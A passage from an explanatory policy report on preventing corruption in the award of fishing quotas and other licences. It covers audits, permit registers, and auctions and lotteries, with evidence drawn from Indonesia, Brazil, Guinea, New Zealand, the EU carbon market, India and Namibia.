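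An allocation audit examines the ministry, so a ministry that picks the firm reviewing its awards creates the same conflict. The nearest evidence comes from Italy, where mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' accounts until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment. Each town switched when its current auditor's term expired (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*), so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budget balances and repaid more debt, and the effect was largest where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery among unqualified people would lose some of the benefit. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances and not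 corruption, but a mayor's relationship with an auditor he chooses is close to a minister's relationship with a reviewer he appoints.

### Raising the chance of an audit

Olken's experiment covered 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were each about to surface a road with government money. Normally a project had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and the auditors would read out the results at an open village meeting.

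To measure theft, Olken had his own engineers dig ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so he also built four short test roads, where he knew there was no theft, to measure the normal loss.

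In Olken's study, about 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, and about 19% where an audit was certain. Including culverts and other small works, the figures were 29% and 20%. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points, though in one version of the analysis the fall for roads alone was under five points and could have been due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because villages audited only after the engineers had finished measuring did about as well as those also audited during construction.

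Brazil's programme is closer to what a national government might run permanently. Since 2003 its comptroller-general's office has picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how the mayor's office has spent federal money. The auditors look for fake receipts, unfinished works and companies that exist only on paper, and the office publishes their reports online. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), Avis, Ferraz and Finan counted 2,241 audits of 1,949 municipalities by February 2015.

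Some municipalities were drawn in the lottery more than once, so in the later rounds Avis and colleagues could compare places facing their first audit with places already audited. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited places. It was also 7.5% lower for each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited, but only in places with local media, where a mayor was likely to hear about those audits. The researchers tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better or had received less federal money to steal, and found no support for either explanation.

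This 8% is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points, which were about 30% of the original level of missing money. The two studies also measured different effects. Olken compared an audit that was certain with one that was unlikely. In Brazil every eligible municipality faced the same odds in each lottery, and the 8% is the lasting effect of a past audit, probably because the experience made mayors think another audit was more likely or would have worse consequences for them.

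Another Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig (2015), is closer to Olken's. As Avis and colleagues describe it, the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit a random 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised the chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Officials in public purchasing choose among competing companies under stated rules, so this may be the best available evidence on how audits would affect licence awards.

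The timing of audits also matters. In Puerto Rico, where mayors could anticipate the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. A licensing body that knows it will be audited every four years could likewise delay its worst awards until the years between audits.

A country with only one fisheries ministry can't use a lottery to decide which ministries to audit, but auditors could pick award files at random. Random sampling suits small licences better than large ones. If auditors check a tenth of the files, they have a 90% chance of missing a minister's only corrupt award, and a single award may account for most of the rent. It would be safer to audit every award above a certain value and sample the rest.

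The main reason for caution about Olken's result is that the sums were small. An average project cost about US$8,900, and the audits saved roughly US$700 a village. The threat of embarrassment at a village meeting is unlikely to restrain someone who can sell a quota for a million dollars, even though it may restrain someone who can steal a few hundred dollars' worth of gravel.

Allocation auditors also have less to measure. Olken's engineers could dig up a road, but no physical test can show that the wrong company won a quota. The auditor has to compare the award with the rules, and rules as loose as Namibia's list of eleven unweighted factors give him almost nothing to compare it with. Precise criteria therefore make audits more effective by making bad awards easier to recognise.

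Audits are less useful against honest mistakes. Avis and colleagues separated corruption from mismanagement and found no sign that earlier audits had reduced mismanagement. South Africa's muddled scoring of fishing rights looks more like mismanagement, and the threat of an audit alone might not have prevented it. An auditor could have caught some of the errors by recalculating the scores before the department announced its decisions, though this would have corrected the errors rather than deterred them.

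### Findings with no penalty behind them

Nearly a fifth of the road money in the villages Olken studied went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings concerned procedure. In half of the villages the daily expenditure ledger broke the rules, in 38% officials had not followed the proper tendering process, and in 28% they lacked paperwork for deliveries of materials. Villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

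Village heads probably feared losing office more than any other penalty. Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the head faced re-election within two years. His estimates imply that audits in those villages would bring missing spending down to about 6%.

In Brazil, legal penalties seem to have mattered more than elections. A past audit made a municipality 20% more likely to face later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction. Using a model of mayors' decisions, Avis and colleagues estimated that fear of legal penalties accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption, and that raising those penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by nearly 10%. These two estimates depend on assumptions about how mayors think, so they are less secure than the comparison between municipalities.

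Gujarat's polluters responded to penalties too. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where a pollution reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. This difference probably explains why truthful audits led the worst polluters to clean up but had little effect on plants slightly over the limit. Better compliance audits are unlikely to achieve much if the licensing authority never suspends a licence.

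Audit findings about procedure may matter more in licensing than in village road projects, because a court can cancel an award over a faulty process without proof of a bribe, as India's Supreme Court did with the telecoms licences. Cancellation threatens the company more than the minister. He loses the bribe only if the company can get its money back, so deterring him also requires a risk to his job.

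### Abuse that moves to what nobody checks

Olken's auditors examined the accounts and the roads, but not who got the jobs. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials became eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with other villagers. For relatives of the project's head, the increase was 14 points. These are large effects, since only 30% of households had someone working on the project.

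Olken's evidence fits the idea that officials who could steal less money gave out more favours, though he treats it as suggestive. Officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. The innocent explanation is that officials who were worried about the audit hired people they trusted to work hard. If so, villagers with many other social ties should also have benefited, and Olken found no clear sign that they did.

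The evidence from Brazil is more hopeful. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, found that audited municipalities provided the same services with fewer workers and relied less on discretion in hiring. One possible reason for the difference is that Brazilian mayors could not easily predict what the auditors would examine. After the lottery picks a municipality, the comptroller's office also draws the projects at random, and auditors who see something suspicious elsewhere have to ask headquarters before pursuing it.

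Officials could move the abuse to whichever of the six licensing steps the auditors skip, such as drafting the criteria or keeping the register. A minister might also ask companies to hire his relatives instead of paying him bribes, which a check of the scoresheets would never reveal. An audit office could respond by choosing at random each year which step to examine, from setting the total catch to renewing licences, and keeping the choice secret until its staff arrive.

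Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the spending. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, and less of the wage money went missing, but there was no effect on the money missing from materials, which made up most of the cost. He suspects workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to question spending on materials. Rival applicants for a fishing quota have a personal stake like the workers', because they may gain the tonnes that a favoured company loses. Nobody has the same stake in whether the total catch is set too high, so professional auditors are most needed to check for abuse at that stage.

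### Should the regulator choose whom to inspect?

Inspecting everyone equally or at random would leave officials less room to misuse their judgement about whom to inspect, but when the same four economists tested something close to this in Gujarat, the plants that got extra inspections complied only slightly better. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which partly overlapped with their study of auditors. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants, and assigned the extra inspections at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments.

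The regulator was busier but not much more effective. In an earlier version under the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that the treated plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but that the regulator did not find a larger number of extreme polluters. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used a model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

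This is consistent with the case for assigning auditors by lottery. The 2013 study used a lottery to assign auditors to plants, which stopped plants from choosing lenient ones. The 2018 study used a lottery to select plants for the extra visits, so many of those visits went to plants with little to find.

The threefold advantage comes from a simulation and is an average across plants. A regulator could target dirty plants well in general and still protect two or three whose owners had friends in government. The result is good evidence that inspectors' local knowledge helps with compliance checks, but much weaker evidence for giving officials discretion over awards. An inspector learns from every visit whether he guessed right, while a minister who grants a fifteen-year fishing right may have left office before anyone knows whether he chose well. The minister's decision is also worth far more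 to anyone willing to pay a bribe.

A fisheries regulator could keep most of the benefit of targeting inspections and still expose favouritism by choosing, say, 80 of its 100 yearly inspections and letting an outside body draw the other 20 by lot. If the random inspections keep finding serious breaches at companies that inspectors have ignored for years, the inspectors are either badly informed or protecting someone. Random inspections would also help reveal persecution. A company inspected ten times in a year might be a notorious offender, or the minister might want to ruin it. Outsiders can tell which more easily if they have independent results from that company and similar ones.

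## Why keep permits and their register away from the office that decides?

If the office that awards fishing quotas also keeps the quota register, its staff can change an entry before an auditor checks it, and the auditor may have no other record to compare it with. The remedy is to have someone with no say in who gets a quota keep both the permits and the register.

The custodian holds, dates and seals the permits, so the deciding official needs an accomplice to exceed the total or to backdate or forge a permit. He also needs one to move 1,000 tonnes quietly from one company to another, or to delete the entry of a company that has offended him. Quebec's liquor commission cancelled Frank Roncarelli's licence openly, which gave Roncarelli something to sue over. A minister who could edit the register might instead delete a licence and claim that it had expired.

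### Counting the permits

A custodian can check for missing permits the way a shopkeeper checks for missing stock:

opening stock + permits authorised − permits issued = closing stock

"Authorised" here means new permits that the custodian has lawfully added to the stock. Suppose each permit allows a company to catch 100 tonnes. The custodian starts March with 40 unissued permits, the ministry releases another 1,000 tonnes from its reserve, and the custodian records issuing 30 permits that month.

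| | Permits | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Unissued on 1 March | 40 | 4,000 |
| Authorised in March | +10 | +1,000 |
| Issued in March | −30 | −3,000 |
| Should remain on 31 March | 20 | 2,000 |
| Found in the safe | 18 | 1,800 |
| Missing | 2 | 200 |

The count can balance even when something is wrong. If the safe holds 20 permits but the ministry's published awards for March cover only 28, two of the 30 permits went out without a decision. So the custodian has to match every permit to a published award, including the company's name and the tonnage.

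The count needs a separate line for cancelled permits, and the custodian should count a permit as cancelled only after getting it back. Otherwise, staff can explain any gap by claiming the missing permits were cancelled. In an electronic system, the unissued stock is a balance in a database, and that balance plus the holders' balances must equal the authorised total. Someone outside the office should repeat the count, since a dishonest custodian could falsely report that it balanced.

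### Wildlife permits in Guinea

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES, 1973) requires permits for exports of the animals and plants it lists. In each member country, a Management Authority both decides on applications and issues the permits. Under the treaty, each permit must carry a control number and the authority's name and any stamp. An export permit is valid for at most six months, and the authority must mark copies as copies. A later CITES resolution calls for the permit's number, date, signature and stamp on every page of an annex, and allows the treaty's Secretariat to arrange printing on security paper for countries that want it. Under CITES guidance, customs officers or other inspectors should also write the quantity on the permit at export, then sign and stamp it.

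These rules make it harder for a smuggler to forge a permit, but they help much less when the suspect works inside the issuing authority, as he did in Guinea.

In late 2010 the CITES Secretariat learned of increasingly regular exports of chimpanzees from Guinea, on permits that described them as captive-bred. It later established that nobody in Guinea bred CITES-listed species commercially. *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (CITES, 2014) reports that Secretariat staff visited in September 2011 and asked the permitting authority for copies of every permit issued since 2009. The authority handed over 126 export permits, none of them for a chimpanzee or gorilla, although allAfrica puts reported exports of great apes to China at about 150.

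China said it had let the apes in only after Guinea's authority confirmed each export permit in writing. This confirmation meant little because it came from the office under suspicion. No independent body had copies of the permits. The treaty does not require countries to send their permits to the Secretariat, and in 2014 none of the 179 members routinely did. But China had reported the imports in its annual trade figures, so the gap in Guinea's files was obvious to anyone with both sets of records.

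Guinean authorities arrested Ansoumane Doumbouya, the former head of the Management Authority, in August 2015. Fox News reports that he was carrying blank official export permits. Outhwaite (2020) says in *Accessing, harvesting and trading in wildlife*, a brief from the wildlife-trade group TRAFFIC, that Doumbouya was caught selling signed official documents he had kept after leaving the post. A count of the unissued permits on his last day could have shown that some were missing.

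He received an 18-month sentence, but sources disagree about the offence. AllAfrica reports that he was convicted of selling fraudulent permits and that Guinea's president later pardoned him. Animal People Forum, an advocacy group, says he was convicted of assuming an official position without authority and that the court did not admit the permits as evidence. It remains unclear who issued the great-ape permits.

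Guinea had another custody failure a decade later, this time over rosewood. In 2021 the treaty's Standing Committee let the country export up to 14,000 cubic metres of logs that predated the species' protection, despite a trade ban. An inventory found 12,882 cubic metres. According to CITES, the authority had to send a copy of each certificate directly to the importing country and the Secretariat before the containers left, as a safeguard.

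CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2025) reports that the authority issued over 350 certificates, for more than 20,000 cubic metres. Subtracting 20,000 from the 12,882 cubic metres authorised gives a closing stock of minus 7,118. The authority replied that many of the certificates were invalid, but the Secretariat asked for a list of these and never received one. The excess may have arisen partly because officials counted the volume China had accepted rather than the volume they had certified. According to CITES, China told Guinea in June 2023 that it had accepted 9,605 cubic metres, and the authority kept issuing certificates on the basis of that figure.

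The Secretariat found the excess by asking China and the shipping company. Photographs from China also showed reddish logs that had probably been cut more recently than the rest. Guinea's environment minister suspended the authority's two officials, but they kept their jobs in the forestry directorate. Two colleagues from that directorate replaced them, so custody stayed in the same department.

The Standing Committee had also told Guinea to manage permits electronically, keep using security paper and stamps, and send the Secretariat copies every six months. Guinea has since reported that it set up a database and issued no permits in 2024. Under draft rules for electronic permits in a French-language CITES document, an authenticated user's login would replace the handwritten signature and seal. A country would have to notify the Secretariat immediately when a user lost access.

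If importing countries had accepted only electronic permits, the papers that Doumbouya allegedly kept would have been useless. But an official still in office would have a valid login, and if his staff ran the database, he could also have them alter the entries. With electronic permits, as with digital keys for computing power, a government must still decide who controls the system.

### New Zealand's industry-owned register

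In New Zealand, a separate organisation, FishServe, runs the public registers of fishing quota, catch entitlements, permits and vessels for the Ministry for Primary Industries. Companies own quota as tradable shares in each fish stock, and each share entitles its owner to a number of kilograms every year, called an annual catch entitlement. FishServe is a subsidiary of the industry body, Seafood New Zealand. It ran the quota registry under contract from 1999 and took it over in 2001 under a policy of handing such work to the industry. NZ Herald put the cost of the new system at NZ$14 million, to come from industry levies.

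The government keeps a good deal of control. The order now in force, New Zealand Legislation's *Fisheries (Transfer of Functions, Duties, and Powers to Commercial Fisheries Services Limited)* (2023), expires on 30 September 2028 and does not let FishServe set catch limits. The Crown owns all the data and can use them free of charge. FishServe must record when it received each document, who has had access to it and who could have altered it. It must also compare reported catches with the limits and send the minister the results. The minister writes the standards FishServe must meet, as New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries (Standards and Specifications) Notice 2013* (2013) shows, and the law allows the government to revoke the transfer.

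New Zealand's *Fisheries Act 1996* makes it hard to change the catch register unnoticed. The register must show every entitlement held at any time in the year, and every transfer with both parties' names, the weight, the date and the time. If FishServe corrects an entry, the register shows the correction with its own date and time. A company whose entitlement disappeared from the register could therefore show that it had once been listed. Before registering a transfer, FishServe must check that the seller owns what it is selling and that nobody has registered a competing claim. A private deal outside these rules has no effect under the Act.

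Anyone can inspect the registers and buy copies. Holders have a strong reason to check their own entries, because the Crown does not compensate people who lose money through an error in the register. Namibia's law also provided for public inspection, but the ministry that made the awards kept the register closed.

Besides keeping the register, FishServe issues fishing permits and decides applications from businesses that want a licence to receive fish. These decisions are less tempting to sell than a quota award, because they are governed by the minister's standards and applicants are not competing for the same tonnes.

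### The European carbon thefts

In the European Union's carbon market, a company needs one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. In 2010 each member state still kept its own electronic registry of who held allowances, and companies could transfer allowances between countries in a few clicks.

Europe's emissions trading system had a first security breach in early 2010, according to the European Commission notice reprinted in OPCOM's *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011). IEEE Spectrum's *Security Breach Closes European Emissions Trading Systems* reports that in November thieves took 1.6 million allowances, worth at least €15 million, from the Romanian unit of the cement company Holcim. In January 2011 another 475,000 disappeared from the Czech registry. Mongabay (2011) traces them to an account in Poland, then to Estonia and Liechtenstein, where the trail ended. The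 thieves had posed as the companies that owned the allowances, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011).

On 19 January the Commission halted trading in all the national registries. Governments could still allocate allowances, and companies could still hand them in to cover their emissions. EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* puts the January losses at up to two million allowances, while I4CE's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011) says several million were believed stolen.

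The reconciliation in the table above would not have caught these thefts. Nobody created extra allowances, so the total still balanced, and each transfer appeared to come from the rightful owner. Every allowance had a serial number, but an analyst quoted by Cedrec said thieves could sell the allowances long before anyone traced them, perhaps to a buyer unaware they were stolen. A custodian therefore also needs to check that the holder has agreed to a transfer.

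Each registry had to meet minimum security requirements before it could reopen (IISD, 2011). Spain's was the seventh to do so, on 16 February (European Commission, 2011). The Commission also announced measures on suspicious requests to open accounts and better training for registry users, and planned to strengthen the legal basis for its security measures (IISD, 2011).

The EU then replaced the national registries with a single Union registry. Thieves had been able to break into the least secure national registry and sell the stolen allowances anywhere in the market, so one country's good security did little to protect its buyers from them. A single registry can apply the same controls to every account. In a 2015 report, the European Court of Auditors noted that reported incidents had fallen markedly but still called the Union registry "high-risk". The auditors wanted tighter checks on people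 opening accounts and better monitoring of transactions.

### Corrupt awards with the right paperwork

A custodian has to issue a permit when the minister sends a properly authorised award, even if the minister took a bribe for it. Namibia's 2015 amendment made quota for the state company Fishcor lawful on its face, so a custodian would have had to record it. Custodians also can't easily detect when a permit is based on false information. Outhwaite cites a study of the Brazilian Amazon in which logging permits listed more high-value timber than the forest inventory suggested was there. Loggers allegedly used the surplus to pass off illegally cut wood as legal, which they could have done even if every permit matched its authorisation exactly.

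Before issuing a permit, a custodian can still require things such as a published decision, room under the total limit, proof that the company exists and the name of its beneficial owner. If the allegations in Namibia are true, these checks might have stopped Namgomar, the unregistered Angolan company, unless someone forged its papers.

The checklist should be short and leave no room for judgement. A custodian who could refuse an award because it seemed unwise would become a second decision-maker, and the winner might have to bribe both offices. He could also delay the permit to extort money, as the licensing office can, so the law could give him, say, five working days to issue it or publish which checklist item was missing.

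### Who watches the custodian?

FishServe's ownership by Seafood New Zealand is an obvious worry. The New Zealand Sport Fishing Council (2025), which speaks for recreational fishers, calls Seafood New Zealand a "commercial industry lobby" and wants independent monitoring of the commercial fleet. Seafood New Zealand's chairman, Craig Ellison, has said that an appointment to FishServe's board "highlights the independence of the organisation's processes", but an owner's assurance is weak evidence of independence.

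Rivalry between fishing companies is a better protection, at least for the quota register. If FishServe credited one company with another's shares, the company that lost them would notice and could prove it. But if the whole fleet were under-reporting its catch, every company might gain from FishServe staying silent, so the ministry needs its own information about what boats land.

The 2023 order requires FishServe to appoint the auditor who checks the information it gives the minister. Gujarat's factory auditors had the same conflict of interest. New Zealand could avoid it by having the Auditor-General choose the auditor and making FishServe pay.

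### One register, one target

If every permit is kept in one place, a thief or a corrupt custodian needs access to only one system. Two-person approval reduces this danger, because a transfer or new permit entered by one employee takes effect only when another approves it from a separate account. If each employee has a 10% chance of taking a bribe and they decide independently, the chance that both would is 1%. If the same minister appoints and can dismiss both, the chance could be close to 10%. The second approver should therefore work for a different body.

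Companies can use the same method to protect their own accounts. With it, the carbon thieves would have needed to impersonate two people at each company instead of one. Even a one-day delay on large transfers, with a message to the real owner, would have given the owner a chance to object. A delay is inconvenient for traders who want to sell within minutes, but a fishing company can usually wait a day.

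If competitors, journalists and a national archive each download a public register every night, their copies will still show any holder who is later deleted from it. The copies would also help to rebuild the register after an attack. But the carbon thefts were over too quickly for nightly copies to have stopped them.

Some information may need protection. According to CITES, some countries' laws keep traders' names confidential, so authorities may refuse to release them. New Zealand publishes names and holdings, but people can ask to have their address withheld if disclosing it would endanger them or their family. This seems a reasonable compromise for valuable public rights, because a register without names would hide most of the abuses that outsiders could otherwise detect.

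### Does separate custody reduce corruption?

Nobody appears to have tested whether moving permits and registers to a separate custodian reduces corruption in licensing. The EU's fall in reported incidents comes closest to a measured result, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and several security changes came in over the same years. The thefts were also committed by people impersonating companies, not by officials selling permits. New Zealand's separate register has operated for decades, but that is weak evidence of how one would perform under a minister determined to cheat.

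Guinea's cases are evidence that an issuing office can't be relied on to check itself, but they don't show that a custodian would have stopped the abuse. Researchers could test whether a custodian helps by comparing random samples of permits presented at foreign ports with the issuing country's records, before and after a custodian took over. If countries switched at different times, those that had not yet switched could serve as the comparison group, as in Vannutelli's study of Italian towns.

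## Would auctions, lotteries or fixed shares do better than judging applicants?

Criteria, audits and separate custody are meant to make officials choose honestly among applicants. A government can instead remove that choice by selling the licence to the highest bidder, drawing lots, serving applicants in the order they apply, or dividing the resource into shares according to past use. Officials still have to write and apply the rules of each method, and a minister can use those rules to favour a company.

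### What an auction leaves to officials

In a sealed-bid auction, each company submits one secret offer, and the highest bidder usually pays what it offered. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest offer instead, which protects it somewhat if it was too optimistic. In an ascending auction, companies openly outbid each other until only one remains.

For the invented quota of 10,000 tonnes worth 2,000 a tonne, competing bidders could cut the rent from 15 million to 1 million. But an official can bring the rent back by writing the entry rules so that only one company may bid. That company will offer the reserve price, the lowest the state will accept, and if that is 500 a tonne, the company again gains 15 million. The official can also leak a rival's sealed bid. A company that would have offered 1,800 a tonne saves almost 4 million if it learns that 1,401 is enough to win.

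Lot size also affects who can bid. At 1,900 a tonne, the whole quota sold as one lot costs 19 million, which only a large company can raise. If it is split into lots of 100 tonnes, a small company can buy one for 190,000.

Governments sometimes ask companies to bid with more than money. IGF and ATAF list investment, local content and production schedules as possible parts of a bid, and warn that auctions with several such factors are hard to score. Someone has to decide how many local jobs are worth a million in cash, which brings back much of the judgement that the auction was supposed to remove.

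### Auctions and negotiations in Texas

The best evidence on price comes from oil and gas. *Relinquishing Riches* (Covert and Sweeney, 2022) compares more than 1,500 leases of state-owned minerals in Texas from 2004 to 2016. The state auctioned some of them. On other parcels, a 1919 law requires the private owner of the land surface to negotiate with oil companies on the state's behalf, in return for half the proceeds. Legislators decided which parcels each rule covered in the early twentieth century, long before anyone knew that fracking would make the shale underneath valuable. The method was therefore close to random among neighbouring parcels leased at about the same time.

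Auctioned leases brought in at least 55% more money upfront and produced 40% more oil and gas. Including royalties, Covert and Sweeney estimate that auctions increased total payments by about $341,000 a lease. The extra output matters because a higher price alone might only have moved money from the oil companies to the sellers. Upfront payments and output were also higher for auctioned leases when the researchers compared leases held by the same company, so auctions were probably better at matching each parcel with the company that could make the most of it.

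Theory did not guarantee this result. Covert points out in a Chicago Booth article that the company with the most to gain might stay out of an auction because working out what a lease is worth costs money.

The negotiators in Texas were landowners, not officials, and the law forbade them to make side deals. They did all the work of finding a company but received only half of the reward, so they may have bargained less hard. The study measured what sellers lose without open competition, even if nobody takes a bribe, and did not measure corruption.

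### India's coal auctions

After the Supreme Court cancelled the allocation of 204 coal blocks in 2014, India's government began to auction them. It offered 38 mines in February and March 2015 and sold 29. Companies submitted an initial price, and the half of qualified bidders with the best prices, or the top five if that was more, then competed online. Steel and cement companies bid upwards. For mines reserved for power stations, the government wanted cheap electricity, so companies bid downwards. If the price reached zero, they then bid upwards on how much they would pay the state.

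CAG's *Audit Report on e-Auction of Coal Mines* (2016) judged the auctions an improvement on the screening committee, but the auditors also found mistakes and unexplained decisions at almost every stage:

- **Entry.** The coal ministry barred West Bengal's state power company from two auctions for not paying a levy that, under the law's own definition, it did not owe. A month later the ministry accepted that definition and gave the company six mines without an auction.
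- **Reserve prices.** Valuation errors made the minimum price too low for six mines and the upfront payment too low for 15.
- **Bidding rules.** The ministry introduced the switch to upward bidding on the day bids were due, then extended the deadline by three days.
- **Acceptance.** The ministry questioned eight winning bids because the companies had made few offers. The office running the auctions found no conclusive proof of collusion, but the ministry rejected three of the bids anyway, without any published test. The companies went to court.

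The ministry argued that written guidelines would weaken its right to cancel a sale. CAG answered that officials had applied tests to the eight bids, so they could have written those tests down beforehand. A power to reject suspicious bids is useful against collusion, but if the grounds for rejection aren't published, a minister can also use it to get rid of a winner he dislikes.

Collusion was a real risk. In 11 of the 29 successful auctions, two or three of the finalists came from the same corporate group. At one unnamed mine, three of the five finalists did. Of those three, one won, one never bid, and one bid once, from the winner's internet address. One of the two outsiders did not bid either, so the group had only one competitor, and none of this broke the rules.

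The ministry replied that joint ventures had helped smaller companies take part, and that every auction included at least three independent companies. A government official quoted in Business Standard's *Coal mine auction system restricts competition* added that joint ventures made up only 6% of the finalists and won once. These answers don't fully answer the objection, because a group can bid through ordinary subsidiaries as well as joint ventures, and a company that qualifies but never bids puts no pressure on the price. The ministry changed the rule for the next round so that extra finalists from one group no longer took up places.

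Competition has often been weak since then, and when there is hardly any, the official who sets the reserve price more or less sets the final price. India opened coal mining to commercial companies in 2020, and bidders now offer a percentage of revenue. According to the Ministry of Coal, the fourteenth round offered 41 blocks in October 2025 and sold five. Indian PSU's *Three Coal Blocks Successfully Auctioned in 13th Round* reports that the state-owned Damodar Valley Corporation won two large blocks in the previous round with offers of 5.5%, against a reserve of 4%.

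Winning offers have ranged from 5% to 288.25% of revenue. At the top of that range, a company owes the state nearly three times the revenue on which its share is calculated, so it may never find mining worthwhile. The company that most overestimates a resource tends to win it, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

Auctions have not brought mines into production quickly either, though permits from other offices caused much of the delay. The Ministry of Coal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 60 producing mines among the 139 allocated under the law that followed the cancellations. By November 2025, all the blocks allocated since then had earned the state about 27,777 crore rupees, excluding royalties and taxes. That total overstates what auctions raised, because some of it came from blocks given to state companies without bidding.

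### Namibia's auctions of government quota

In 2020 Namibia began auctioning the "governmental objectives" quota that had gone to Fishcor. The first attempt nearly failed completely. Fifty-two companies took part in August and 13 won, according to The Villager's *Govt objective fishing quota raises N$8,4m*. The finance minister, Iipumbu Shiimi, announced that the sale had raised N$627.9 million, twice the value at reserve prices. In NBC's *Government raises over N$600 million from fishing quotas auction*, he called this proof that the government had been right to test the market.

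Most of the winners then asked for more time. The government held a second round of evaluation on 9 September and accepted 18 bids worth N$464.9 million, with payment due in six days. In the end five companies paid N$8.4 million, just over 1% of the sum first announced.

Shiimi admitted that the government had rushed. The hake season was about to close, and the law did not let him extend it. He said that most, if not all, bidders owned no vessels, while many companies with vessels stayed away or bid below the reserve, according to Namibian Sun's *Quota auction disaster*. The fishing industry's confederation opposed the auction.

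Winners could resell their quota, as Tlhage reported in *Floodgates open for quota 'middlemen'*. They had not put down a deposit, so a speculator could bid high, look for a buyer with a boat and walk away if he found none. Shiimi promised to require payment guarantees and proof of access to a vessel in future, Brandt reported in New Era.

The Ministry of Finance and Public Enterprises' *Terms of Issue for Disposal of Governmental Objective Fish Quota* (2023), for a sale of 600 tonnes of monkfish, required each bidder to deposit the full reserve price of the tonnes it bid for or provide a bank guarantee for its whole bid. A bidder that won and did not pay lost its deposit. The terms also usefully separated duties: the finance ministry ranked the bids by price, and the fisheries minister issued the quota only after receiving notice of the award and proof of payment. However, companies could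 send their bids by email, so anyone with access to the inbox might have read them early and tipped off a competitor.

By May 2026, the finance and fisheries ministries were reporting "a substantial improvement in prices" and no unsold fish, in a joint statement quoted in The Brief's *Govt fish quota auctions raise N$68.4 million* (2026).

| | August–September 2020 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse mackerel offered (tonnes) | 72,000 | 11,037 |
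| Hake offered (tonnes) | 11,000 | 1,720 |
| Monkfish offered (tonnes) | 392 | None |
| Total sold (tonnes) | 1,709 | 12,757 |
| Money raised (N$) | 8.4 million | 68.4 million |

In 2026, companies asked for about 24,000 tonnes of horse mackerel, more than twice the amount on offer, and for nearly five times the available hake. The average price for horse mackerel caught by freezer vessels was N$3,640 a tonne. In the Fishrot case, Samherji's company allegedly paid Namgomar N$500 a tonne. Prices have risen since then, and the two deals may have had different terms, but the gap gives some idea of what a favoured company could gain.

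The smaller sale was easier to fill but raised much less than the six auctions of 2021, which brought in N$567 million from 86,040 tonnes, according to The Brief's *Government raises N$567m from 2021 fish quota auctions* (2022). Even then, bidders left 27,300 tonnes of horse mackerel unsold, which the fisheries ministry sold directly to the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo for N$85.7 million. Shiimi said this was the average auction price, but the figures he gave parliament, which Tlhage reports in *Fish auctions rake in N$408m for Covid*, work out at about N$3,140 a tonne for the Congolese sale and N$2,140 for the auction. The mix of freezer and fresh fish might explain the difference. The 2023 terms ruled out disposing of unsold quota outside the auction, which removed an opportunity for private deals.

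Most of the government's quota is still not auctioned. For 2026 the fisheries ministry set aside 69,706 tonnes of horse mackerel for governmental objectives, 35% of the total allowable catch, according to The Namibian's *Govt reserves 35% of horse mackerel TAC* (2026). The May auction accounted for about 16% of this. The remaining 58,669 tonnes would be worth roughly N$200 million at the May prices, though selling that much more would have lowered prices. Under the 2015 amendment, the minister can designate who catches this fish, on Cabinet's direction, and also decides how much to leave out of the auction, so even a clean auction does little to restrain the minister.

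### Queues and lotteries

Under first come, first served, an official decides when applications open, which ones are complete and what time to stamp on them. India's telecoms minister used a deadline to influence which companies got licences. The method still suits mineral exploration, where a company may deserve a reward for looking first.

In a lottery, every eligible applicant has a known chance of winning, which speed and contacts do not improve. If officials hold the draw in public, a minister can sell the result only by rigging it. The minister can still decide who may enter, how large each prize is and whether winners may resell.

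A lottery is vulnerable to owners who enter more than once. Suppose 100 companies enter a draw for one quota, each with a 1% chance. If one owner instead submits 20 applications through shell companies, his chance rises to nearly 17% (20 of 119 entries). Officials therefore need to know who the beneficial owners are, just as they do when they score applicants.

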